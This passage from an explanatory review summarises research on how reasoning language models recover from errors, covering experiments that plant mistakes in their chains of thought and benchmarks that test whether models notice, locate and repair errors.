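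Models often found a better interpretation but lost it later in their reasoning. This happened to between 7.7% and 60.2% of the better interpretations, depending on the model. Many models also noticed problems without fixing them. Between 32.7% and 66.9% of the traces where a model pointed out a conflict between an answer and the evidence contained no effective revision afterwards.

On balance, though, revision helped. In traces that showed both a first and a final answer, every model's final answers were more accurate than its first ones, by 0.6 to 11.4 points. Qwen 3.8 Max, which had the highest overall accuracy, corrected 22.8% of its wrong first answers and abandoned 5.9% of its correct ones. Comparisons between models are less reliable because the visible traces varied in length, from about 100 characters per puzzle (roughly one sentence) for GPT-5.6 Sol to 19,000 for Kimi K3. GPT-5.6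 Sol's traces probably left out most of its reasoning.

Guo and colleagues also experimented with traces in which a model had noticed a conflict but still favoured a wrong answer. The model continued either with all its earlier reasoning or with only the puzzle and a standard summary of the evidence and the conflict. Qwen 3.7 Plus kept the wrong answer in 56.7% of 60 cases with its earlier reasoning and in 25.0% with the summary. For Qwen 3.8 Max, the figures were 47.7% and 9.1% of 44 cases.

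The earlier text therefore made both models more likely to stick with a wrong answer, much as superseded facts kept influencing the models in Ding's tests. But removing it raised the share of correct answers only from 10.0% to 18.3% for Qwen 3.7 Plus, and from 11.4% to 15.9% for Qwen 3.8 Max, because the models mostly switched to different wrong answers. Removing the text also led to more mistakes when the current answer was right.

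### Hard problems as a common cause

An early error can appear harmful even if it has no effect on the final answer. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at easy problems and 100 at hard ones. It gets 90% of the easy attempts and 20% of the hard ones right, whether or not it makes an early error. If it makes early errors far more often on the hard problems, the attempts with early errors will be right less often overall because more of them are at hard problems.

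| Problems | Attempts with an early error | Of these, correct | Attempts without one | Of these, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 9 | 90 | 81 |
| Hard | 60 | 12 | 40 | 8 |
| All | 70 | 21 (30%) | 130 | 89 (68%) |

The early errors have no effect on the chance of success, although the bottom row alone makes them appear to cut it by more than half. The comparison is confounded because the errors tend to happen on problems the model would have gotten wrong anyway.

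Several findings about early commitment are open to this objection. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that a wrong first step is usually followed by a wrong final answer. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) reports that a model that answers a question wrongly without reasoning often gives the same wrong answer after full reasoning. The model may be stuck on its first answer, or it may not know enough to find a better one. Hard problems could also explain the early failures that Zhu and colleagues observed and the long traces that followed them.

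Comparing different attempts at the same problem partly controls for difficulty. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro did this for mathematics, also controlling for sampling randomness, the accuracy gap between traces with and without a shift shrank from 18 percentage points to 8. On the crossword clues, the advantage of traces with a shift fell from 11 points to 3 and was no longer statistically significant. Difficulty therefore seems to explain much of both differences.

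The remaining gap in mathematics does not show that shifts do harm. One attempt at a problem may start with a sensible method and another with a hopeless one. If the model is more likely to change course when it is making no progress, traces with a shift will be correct less often even if changing course improves their chances. To measure the effect of a shift, researchers would need to know how the same attempt would have ended without it.

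The same study includes an experiment that avoids part of this problem. After the 1.5-billion-parameter model had attempted each problem, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro told it to reconsider, regardless of how the first attempt had gone. Accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, with 50,574 attempts going from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. So reconsideration can help even in a model whose spontaneous shifts are associated with lower accuracy. But the instruction came from outside and applied to a whole attempt, so the result doesn't show whether the model's own changes of course within a trace helped.

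## What happens when errors are planted in a trace

Experimenters can plant a mistake in a trace to see how the attempt ends with and without it. They alter the trace at a chosen point, delete everything after the alteration and let the model continue. They then compare its final answers with those it gives when it continues from the unaltered text.

In the baker's problem, an experimenter might take a trace that correctly reaches 33 rolls, change the 33 to 36, delete the division that followed and have the model continue from there. If the model answers 12 bags, it has carried the error forward, and if it answers 11, it has recovered, overtly or silently. The problem is the same with and without the planted error, so its difficulty can't explain a difference in the results.

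Researchers have planted everything from a single wrong sum to a complete wrong solution, and their results seem to conflict.

### Near-complete recovery from single alterations

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used 600 competition mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems, all of which every model had already solved. They split each correct trace into steps at its blank lines and altered it at the step nearest 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length.

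The researchers tested seven alterations. Two were meant to be harmless: adding a correct step written by another model, and paraphrasing the whole trace so far. Two added noise, either random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The other three were meant to mislead: a wrong step, a made-up mathematical fact, and the opening of a trace about an unrelated topic. Each model continued each altered trace eight times, and the researchers counted the trace as robust if at least five continuations reached the correct answer.

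Most models recovered almost every time, whatever the alteration. In a problem involving nine times an unknown two-digit number, the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by 9. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the wording of the problem. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps, with room to reason between steps.

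Models recovered less well when the alteration came early, and the smallest model recovered less well than the others. Some of the smallest model's failures may be ordinary inconsistency, since a model that has solved a problem once may not solve it five times in eight further attempts. The harmless alterations provide a rough check on this, and models were similarly robust to harmless and misleading alterations.

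### Large losses from bad beginnings

*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* reached a much less favourable conclusion. The researchers first studied unaltered traces on 60 problems from the AIME, a US mathematics competition, with 64 traces per problem. They excluded problems that a model always or never solved, then cut each remaining trace after its first step and made the model answer immediately. When this "forced answer" was wrong, the accuracy of the full trace dropped by 40% on average. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the correlation between the correctness of the forced answer and that of the full trace's answer was 0.60.

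The researchers called a first step "incorrect" if the forced answer was wrong, but such a step may only be incomplete. In the baker's problem, "4 × 12 = 48" is a correct first step, but a model forced to answer there might well give 48. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) supplied only the first step of known-correct solutions to school arithmetic problems, and just 5% of the forced answers were right, compared with 99% after the whole solution. The correlation may therefore mean that attempts succeed more often when the first step already completes most of the solution, so it doesn't show that errors in the first step cause failure.

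A second experiment in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* is better evidence because the researchers controlled the error. They took the write-up from the end of a model's correct attempt and removed the sentences that revealed the final answer. They placed the rest at the start of a new trace as its "first step", added the word "Alternatively" and let the model continue. In the incorrect version, they changed any remaining mention of the answer by 1 or 10. The table shows the percentage of final answers that were correct and how many percentage points the error lowered it.

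| Model | Correct version | Incorrect version | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 95.4 | 64.4 | 31.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8 | 28.5 | 66.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 100.0 | 85.8 | 14.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 96.0 | 46.6 | 49.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4 | 37.0 | 34.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100.0 | 74.7 | 25.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 100.0 | 78.7 | 21.3 |

The researchers describe this as a minor perturbation, and it changes very little of the text. But the model starts from a nearly complete solution with a wrong result, which is a much bigger commitment than one bad step.

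In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) also put text at the very start of the trace, this time from other sources. They mainly tested models of 7 to 70 billion parameters that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The inserted text was either rambling with no useful content, a solution to an unrelated problem, a solution to a slightly different version of the question, or an incorrect solution to the right question. All four kinds lowered accuracy, and in the worst case a model lost 92% of its original accuracy.

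Yang and colleagues showed the models the same text separately and asked whether it addressed the question. The larger models recognised irrelevant text almost perfectly, but often carried on with it when it appeared in their own traces. Li found the opposite in Claude 3 Haiku, which corrected more of its errors than it recognised. The models Yang and colleagues tested were much worse at recognising wrong solutions to the right question.

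Larger models were sometimes more vulnerable. When the inserted text was the first 10% of an irrelevant trace, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. Two other model families showed a similar pattern. Yang and colleagues read 30 of the 70-billion-parameter model's failures. In 28 of them, the model had continued the irrelevant reasoning.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in at least three ways that could affect recovery.

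| Study | Problems | Planted text | Text before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Recum and colleagues | Solved by all nine models | Usually one step | The model's own correct reasoning |
| *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* | Solved by the model being tested | A nearly complete solution with a wrong result | None |
| Yang and colleagues | Not limited to solved problems | From a short opening to a whole trace, written elsewhere | None |

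Other studies have varied these factors separately. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of wrong text in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*. They chose problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved in at least 121 of 128 attempts, took one of its rare wrong attempts at each, and had the model continue from the first 10%, 20%, and so on up to 90% of that attempt. Accuracy tended to fall towards zero as the supplied text got longer, though not always steadily. A short opening may end before the mistake, which would explain part of the fall. Still, supplying enough of a model's own wrong solution can usually make it fail a problem it nearly always solves.

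Fairly short openings from failed attempts can also lower accuracy. *Well Begun, Half Done* (2025) reports that starting from the first 15% of a wrong attempt reduced accuracy on AIME problems by up to 27.5%. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) found a gap of about 20 points for a 14-billion-parameter model that started from bad openings. However, some of these openings may contain no error and just start with an unpromising method.

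Recovery also depends on what comes before the planted text. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) interrupted the traces of 15 models with text that the same model had written about a different question. Each interruption was a fifth as long as the trace it came from. On mathematics problems that every model had solved in all eight attempts, the models recovered 74.9% of the time on average. They recovered least often when the interruption came at the very beginning, and noticeably more often when it came a fifth of the way through.

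Models usually begin a trace by restating the question, so Li and Goyal repeated the test with the first paragraph of the original trace left in place. Thirteen of the 15 models then recovered more than 83.5% of the time. Restating the question adds no information, but it apparently gives the model something to return to after the inserted text. This could explain much of the difference between the results of Yang and colleagues, whose models had written nothing before the inserted text, and those of von Recum and colleagues, whose models had always written at least an opening.

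Who wrote the trace seems to matter less. Von Recum and colleagues altered traces 30% of the way through and had a different model continue them. QwQ-32B recovered in 97.1% of cases when continuing the 1.5-billion-parameter model's traces, and in 99.3% when continuing its own. The smaller model recovered in about 65% to 68% of cases with either model's traces. These traces were all correct before the alteration, so the result doesn't show how models treat a wholly wrong solution from another source. But Kim's experiment shows that a model's own wrong text can also be very harmful.

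Planted errors lead to wrong answers much more often on harder problems. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, researchers altered one step in the traces of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, using only questions it had answered correctly. The error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic, 22.3% on a general knowledge test and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The kind of error also differed between these tests, but changing a number led to a wrong answer in 64.5% of cases on one of the harder arithmetic tasks, compared with 3.9% on school arithmetic. How much the number changed made almost no difference.

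The 40.9% figure is probably too high. Two people checked a random sample and found that the error had led to a wrong answer in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. They found lower rates for general knowledge (15%) and school arithmetic (0%).

The problems in the study by von Recum and colleagues were easy enough for a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve, which probably helped the larger models recover. Training may also have helped. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* followed the planted error to a wrong answer in at most 16.8% of cases on any of the three tests, although it was less accurate than Gemma to begin with.

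Newer and larger models have little trouble with a planted error in simple arithmetic. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models partial solutions to school arithmetic problems, with and without one wrong calculation. The wrong calculation reduced accuracy from 80% to 22% for the 3-billion-parameter Ministral and from 98% to 73% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 99% to 92% for GPT-5.2. Accuracy did not fall for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Some of the errors were glaring, such as 40 − 7 = 89, and these models may do less well on plausible mistakes.

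Models that are better at mathematics don't always recover better from irrelevant text. The strongest mathematics model that Li and Goyal tested, AM-Thinking-32B, averaged 82.6% on ordinary tests but recovered only 33.4% of the time. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 59.9% and recovered 98.4% of the time. Mathematical skill may help a model check a subtraction without helping it notice that the whole trace is about another problem.

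The findings therefore appear to conflict mostly because experimenters planted different material at different points in the trace. Reasoning models usually recover from one bad step in otherwise sound reasoning, at least on problems they can comfortably solve. They recover much less often when the trace opens with a wrong or irrelevant line of reasoning, particularly one that has already reached a result.

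### Doubt and the cost of recovery

Von Recum and colleagues noticed that models often wrote "wait" or "let me check" just after an alteration. To measure this, they had a language model judge whether each of the next 20 sentences expressed doubt about the reasoning so far. In unaltered traces, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt. The share rose sharply after noise and misleading text, then returned to normal within about five sentences. It was only slightly higher in traces that ended with the correct answer than in those that didn't.

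Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. Only 6.8% of sentences in the paraphrased text expressed doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in 7.6% of their sentences. Paraphrasing also caused the most consistent loss of accuracy, even though the researchers checked that it preserved the meaning. The researchers conclude that doubt is central to recovery. However, a paraphrase replaced the whole trace so far, while the other alterations changed one step, so the loss could come from the amount of rewritten text. It could also come from some other feature of the text's style.

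A more direct test is to add doubt, which von Recum and colleagues did on the logic problems by inserting "Wait" immediately after each alteration. The added word raised the share of robust traces by 20.5 percentage points when the alteration was an unrelated opening placed 10% of the way through. The gain was only about 1 point after a wrong step or a false fact at the same position, but the models already recovered from nearly all of these without it.

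Accuracy had more room to improve in Yang and colleagues' experiments, where adding "But wait, let me think again" raised it by 15 to 34 points after a complete wrong solution or a complete solution to a slightly different question. Even then, it reached only about half its normal level at best. A general instruction to look for mistakes had almost no effect. *Well Begun, Half Done* similarly found that "wait" and "however" did not enable models to recover from bad openings.

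A model can stop to reconsider and still fail to recover because it checks the wrong thing. In 29 of the 30 failures that Yang and colleagues examined, the model rechecked details of the irrelevant problem without noticing that it was solving the wrong one. Frazier and Rayner proposed something similar for readers of *The horse raced past the barn fell*.

Recovery also makes traces longer. The table gives the change in length, excluding the inserted text, for four of the nine models that von Recum and colleagues tested.

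| Model | Correct step from another model | Wrong step | Wikipedia paragraph | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +14% | +32% | +665% | −37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | +1% | +10% | +54% | −62% |
| QwQ-32B | +8% | +16% | +167% | −44% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | +404% | +390% | +625% | +331% |

Inserting a wrong step made most models' traces only somewhat longer. Part of the increase came from the interruption itself, since a correct step from another model also lengthened most traces. Irrelevant text added far more length. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote about five times as much after any small change, including a harmless one, so its extra length is weak evidence of how hard it was to correct an error.

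### Correct answers after uncorrected errors

A final answer can be right even when the trace never corrects the planted error. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, used GPT-5 to write an arithmetic error for each problem and put it at the start of the model's chain of thought. They scored the result the chain of thought reached separately from the answer the model gave after it.

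In three models of 8 to 32 billion parameters trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the chain of thought on school arithmetic ended with the wrong result but the final answer was right in 55% to 78% of cases. These models explicitly corrected the error in the chain of thought in fewer than 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B explicitly corrected the error more often, in 42.7% of cases, and gave a correct answer after an uncorrected chain of thought in another 20.1%.

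Phan and colleagues attribute the silent recoveries to a hidden ability to detect errors. They also considered whether the models had memorised the answers or solved the problem again at the end. The pattern persisted on newly written problems, which counts against memorisation. It also persisted when the researchers hid the question from the model, but this is weaker evidence against solving the problem again, because a chain of thought often contains enough of the question to redo the calculation.

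The same models rarely recovered from their own mistakes. When an unaltered chain of thought reached a wrong result on school arithmetic, the final answer was right only about 5% to 11% of the time. One likely reason is that natural errors tend to occur on problems the model finds hard, and the ones that remain at the end are those it has already failed to catch. An experimenter, by contrast, can plant an error in a problem the model would otherwise have solved easily. High recovery rates from planted errors are therefore poor estimates of how often models recover in ordinary use.

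Counts of silent and overt recovery also depend heavily on how recoveries are labelled. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, a language model sorted the same recoveries using four differently worded prompts, and the share it labelled silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Two people who labelled a sample agreed on 97.4% of cases, so people can apply the distinction consistently, but the original prompt had led the model to count too many recoveries as overt. The rate of wrong final answers did not depend on the labelling prompt.

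### Where the answer is written

Some experimenters give a model a finished solution with errors in it and ask for the answer, without letting it continue the reasoning. Garcia showed that if errors in the last few steps do the most harm, this may be because they change a line that states the answer, rather than because those steps contain the most important reasoning.

The solutions came from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and ended with a line such as "The answer is 24". When Garcia corrupted the last third of each solution, including that line, the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model fell by 76 percentage points. Corrupting the first or middle third did not lower accuracy. When Garcia removed the answer line but left the reasoning intact, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by only 4 points.

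In another experiment on the same model, Garcia varied the reasoning and the answer line independently. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100 | 40 |
| Wrong reasoning | 95 | 2 |

A correct last line almost completely made up for bad reasoning, but good reasoning only partly protected the model from a wrong last line. Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) had seen a sign of this in reasoning models in *Process or Result?*. They changed one digit in the result of a long multiplication and showed DeepSeek-R1 the altered trace as its "previous thought". The model worked through the calculation again and then gave the altered result, which didn't follow from its own steps. Their tests were very small, with only six word problems.

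Garcia recommends three controls for experiments of this kind:

1. Ask the question without any reasoning. If the model does about as well, it may be ignoring the reasoning, and its resistance to errors means little.
2. Record where the solution states its answer. If the position is always the same, repeat the test with the answer statement removed.
3. Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, and report all three results. An effect at one position can't show whether the model depends on the reasoning there or on a stated answer.

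*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) similarly separates the reasoning from the final answer to test models that grade solutions. It corrupts one and leaves the other unchanged.

The effect weakens in larger models. When correct reasoning ended with a wrong answer line, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model followed that line in 59% of cases, compared with 6% at 14 billion parameters and 1% at 32 billion. Other factors also matter, since the newer Qwen3-14B followed it in 48%. At 14 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 was still much more sensitive to late errors when the answer line was present. At 32 billion, it answered nearly every problem correctly without that line, and corrupting any third of the solution lowered accuracy by at most 2 points.

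Answer placement could also affect experiments in which the model continues the trace. The planted text in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* kept mostly correct reasoning but changed the result, so some models may have copied the number without being misled by the steps. Copying probably doesn't explain the whole loss, because Qwen3-235B lost 21 points and is far larger than the model in which Garcia's effect disappeared.

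The opposite problem may have made late alterations look less harmful in von Recum and colleagues' study. Kang and colleagues found that reasoning models often keep writing well after they first reach an answer. An alteration 90% of the way through a correct trace will therefore often come after the right answer, which the model can repeat.

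## Benchmarks of self-correction

In most benchmarks of self-correction, a model either reviews its finished answer or looks for the first faulty step in a written solution. Early studies judged a review only by whether accuracy went up afterwards. Later studies assess separately whether the model notices an error, locates it and repairs it.

### Reviews that made answers worse

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested a simple form of review. A model answered a question, was prompted to look for problems with its answer, and then answered again with no other feedback. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

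| Model | Questions | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | School arithmetic | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | Common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | School arithmetic | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | Common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | School arithmetic | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| Llama-2-70B | Common sense | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

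Accuracy fell every time, but GPT-4 answered only 200 questions of each kind, so its smaller losses amount to a few answers. The common-sense questions were multiple-choice with plausible wrong options, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the request for a review pushed models towards a different option. After one review, Llama-2's arithmetic score ranged from 43.5% to 58.0% depending on which of three wordings the request used, and all three scores were below that of its first answers.

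Earlier papers had reported gains from review. Two of the methods, Reflexion and RCI, used the correct answer to decide when to stop reviewing. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 84.3% on arithmetic and 89.7% on common sense. Under this rule, review can't replace a right answer with a wrong one, because the model reviews only wrong answers. On a multiple-choice question, a request for review also reveals that the option the model just chose is wrong.

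A third method, Self-Refine, asked the model to write text using a given set of words and then review it. The review request included instructions that were missing from the original prompt. When Huang and colleagues moved those instructions into the original prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8, and reviewing it lowered the score to 75.1.

Reviewing answers also uses computation that could go towards fresh attempts. Several copies of GPT-3.5 that criticised one another's arithmetic reached 83.2% accuracy with six responses, while a majority vote among six separate responses reached 85.3%.

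*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed research up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that models could correct themselves on general tasks through prompting alone. The exceptions were tasks unusually well suited to self-correction, such as those where a model can check each part of its answer separately. Reliable outside feedback and training on large amounts of data both helped.

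In their survey, Kamoi and colleagues also proposed that a fair test should start from the best answer a model can give with the information available during the review. For example, if a model can use a search engine only while reviewing, any improvement may just show that searching helps. They concluded that the main bottleneck was producing accurate feedback, so it is worth testing separately whether models notice errors.

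### Noticing an error

A model can catch many errors by rejecting nearly every answer. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model reviewing its own answers caught a larger share of errors than any other reviewer, but it also rejected 35% of its correct answers. Its reviews did not significantly improve accuracy. A reviewer from a different model family caught fewer errors but produced the only significant improvement.

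The false alarms did little damage. The model wrongly rejected 18 correct answers, but it then gave the same answer again in 15 cases and changed to a wrong one in the other three. A benchmark that contains only wrong answers, like Li's recognition test, would not detect these false alarms.

In ordinary use, users may not ask a model to review its answer. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) studied retraction, in which a model acknowledges, immediately and without prompting, that the answer it just gave is wrong. When asked to name a politician born in New York City, one model answered "Hillary Clinton". Yang and Jia separately asked the model where Clinton was born. They kept only the wrong answers that conflicted with the model's replies to such questions, so the model had the knowledge to retract them.

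They then had each model continue writing from its wrong answer. On questions like the one about politicians, Llama-3.1-8B retracted 25.8% of its wrong answers, Olmo2-7B 13.2% and Qwen2.5-7B 11.2%. On questions asking for a child of a named parent, the figures were 14.8%, 1.5% and 2.9%. Retractions were rare, but 77% to 99% of them applied to wrong answers.

Llama often did not retract an answer because it stopped writing. On the first set of questions, it ended its reply right after the answer 74% of the time. Adding "is" after the name, so that it had to continue, raised its retraction rate to 57.4%, with only a modest increase in false alarms. The same change made no difference on the questions about parents.

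Yang and Jia also trained a probe to tell true answers from false ones on unrelated questions. Its output predicted whether a model would retract an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. They interpret this output as a measure of the model's belief at that moment, which can conflict with the answer it gives when asked separately. When they shifted the internal states towards "incorrect", all three models retracted more than 70% of their answers, including many correct ones, so retraction became more common but no more selective. Yang and Jia excluded reasoning models, which retract much more often.

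### The same error in a user's message and in the model's reply

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether models overlook errors specifically in their own text. In a simple example, the question is what 1 + 1 equals, and the wrong answer is 3. The external version puts the wrong answer in the user's message, and the model replies to it. The internal version puts the same wording at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there.

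The benchmark has 286 trivial questions like this one, 1,313 school arithmetic problems with errors written by GPT-4.1, and 448 harder mathematics problems with errors from real model solutions. Tsui measures the difference between the two versions as a "blind spot":

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the internal error}}{\text{accuracy with the external error}}$$

Suppose a model reaches the right answer 28% of the time after an internal error and 80% of the time after an external one. Its blind spot is $1 - 0.28/0.80 = 0.65$, so it is 65% less likely to reach the right answer when the error is in its own reply.

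The average blind spot across 14 non-reasoning models was 64.5%. Two closed models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%. Reasoning models had small or negative blind spots, which Tsui attributes partly to the many corrections in their training data.

Adding the word "Wait" after the internal error reduced the blind spot of the non-reasoning models by 89.3% on average. On school arithmetic, it raised their accuracy from 18.3% to 79.6%, close to the 88.1% they achieved with external errors. The models could evidently correct most of these errors, but did not do so without the added word.

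Because the blind spot is measured as a ratio, it can be large even for a model that does badly in both versions. Llama-3.1-8B solved 18.1% of the harder mathematics problems after an external error and 2.0% after an internal one, for a blind spot of 89%. Besides whose error it is, the two versions differ in whether a reply is still needed. A user's message calls for one, but "The answer is 3." already looks like a complete reply, so the model can stop there. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the speaker's role from the error's position in the conversation. Some of the benefit of "Wait" may come from keeping the model writing, as "is" did for Llama in Yang and Jia's experiment.

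In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) left a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in the model's own reasoning and told the model to check its work. In some versions, they also repeated the claim, labeled as a user's message, the output of a tool or a stored memory. They measured how often the model explicitly rejected the claim. The most effective label raised this rate significantly in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, by 23 to 93 percentage points. When a user's message repeated the claim, the rate rose from 40% to 90% for GPT-4o and from 53% to 93% for Claude Sonnet 4. The reasoning model gpt-oss-20B started at 77% and did not improve significantly.

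With only 30 problems per combination, these figures are imprecise. Repeating a claim also singles it out, which partly locates the error for the model. Chen and colleagues partly checked this with Qwen2.5-72B by setting off the repeated claim with brackets or a tag but giving it no role. They attribute part of the gain to this marking and the rest to the role. Their measure also excludes silent recovery, which was common. The new labels made corrections more visible but did not improve the final answers.

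Tsui's results on natural errors limit what we can conclude from the 64.5% figure. Tsui took errors that three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the models as if a user had written them. Even when the errors appeared in a user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the set of problems. The blind-spot formula is uninformative here because Tsui selected only errors the models had left uncorrected, so accuracy with the internal error is zero. Tsui treats the percentages as a lower bound on the share of errors these models could have caught.

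Like other results from planted errors, the blind spot is therefore a poor guide to how models handle natural errors. Also, every item in the main benchmark contains an error, so the benchmark can't measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

### Locating the first error

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIG-Bench Mistake, a benchmark that tests whether models can find a faulty step. It contains 2,186 traces by PaLM 2, an older Google model, on five tasks. For four of the tasks, at least three people marked the first logical error in each trace, and they agreed almost perfectly. A program did most of the marking for the fifth, Dyck languages, in which the model has to close a series of brackets in the right order.

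The tested model had to give the number of the first faulty step or say there was none. In one word-sorting trace, the fourth step put *credulity*, *phone* and *ponderosa* in the right order but left out *hypochlorite*. The fifth step gave the complete list in the right order, so the final answer was correct, but the fourth step still counted as the first error.

Von Recum and colleagues later ran newer models on the benchmark and compared the results with Tyen's for GPT-4. The table shows the percentage of traces for which each of three of these models gave the right location.

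| Task | GPT-4 | gpt-oss-120b | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck languages | 17.1 | 73.5 | 88.7 |
| Logical deduction | 40.7 | 78.3 | 82.7 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 44.0 | 90.7 | 91.0 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| Word sorting | 35.0 | 50.7 | 64.3 |

The improvement is large, but the 17.1% somewhat understates what GPT-4 could do, because GPT-4 was shown the whole trace and asked for an immediate answer. When Tyen and colleagues asked about one step at a time, GPT-4 located 44.3% of the errors in a smaller sample of Dyck traces. OpenAI's o3 is now an old model, so its scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do now. Word sorting may be harder because a step that leaves out a word can be wrong without containing a false statement.

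Reasoning seems to account for some of the improvement. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B scored 50.8% on word sorting and the non-reasoning version 2.8%, but the two scored about the same on arithmetic and shuffled objects. Reasoning also doesn't guarantee success, since a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs did worse than GPT-4 on both word sorting and logical deduction.

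Most traces in BIG-Bench Mistake contain an error, so a model that reports errors too readily is penalized only slightly. Models were more likely to find fault with flawless traces when asked about each step separately, as expected, since each question is another chance for a false alarm. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) explains that on ProcessBench, a benchmark of mathematical solutions, researchers usually combine two accuracies: the share of flawless solutions that the model accepts, and the share of faulty solutions in which it finds the first wrong step. Their harmonic mean, called F1, is low if either is low. A model that accepts 90% of flawless solutions but locates only 40% of first errors gets an F1 of 55%, and one that never reports an error gets zero.

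Errors are harder to locate in the work of AI agents. On *AgentProcessBench* (2026), Gemini-3-Flash-Preview judged individual steps correctly 81.6% of the time but found the first error only 65.8% of the time. The paper suggests that an early error causes later ones, which makes the first error hard to identify.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.5-397B could find the first mistake in much longer runs. The runs covered software engineering and computer use, and averaged about 30 steps, with some as long as 200. The best score was 26.8% in software engineering and 32.3% in computer use, and accuracy fell as runs got longer. Guessing one step out of 30 would succeed about 3% of the time, so the models were finding real evidence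 of mistakes, but they usually failed to trace it back to the first one. People agreed fairly well on where the first mistake was, so ambiguity in the runs is unlikely to explain most of the failures.

These models were judging other agents' work, so the scores measure error detection, not self-correction. Rahman and colleagues also recorded what the agents did after their own first mistakes. The agents went on to complete the task in 30.5% of runs and never detected the mistake in 38.5%. Software agents often recovered without noticing their mistake, because error messages and other feedback made up for it. Computer-use agents more often noticed a mistake but remained stuck.

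### Repairing errors without losing right answers

Tyen and colleagues tested repair separately by giving models the location of the first error. Performance improved on all five tasks, and few correct answers became wrong. The models could therefore often continue correctly when given that location.

Repair rates are hard to compare between models because each model makes different errors. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites Li's finding that weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones did, apparently because the stronger models' remaining errors were deeper. A model may therefore have a low repair rate because it avoided the easy mistakes in the first place.

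When a model reviews all its answers, the change in its accuracy depends on how many wrong answers it corrects and how many right answers it makes wrong. Zhang (2026) counted both for 29 open models in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*

| Outcome of review | Llama-3.1-8B, school arithmetic | Llama-3.1-70B, reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Right before and after | 186 | 2,762 |
| Right to wrong | 44 | 159 |
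| Wrong to right | 381 | 122 |
| Wrong before and after | 708 | 227 |
| Wrong answers repaired | 381 of 1,089 (35.0%) | 122 of 349 (35.0%) |
| Right answers lost | 44 of 230 (19.1%) | 159 of 2,921 (5.4%) |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

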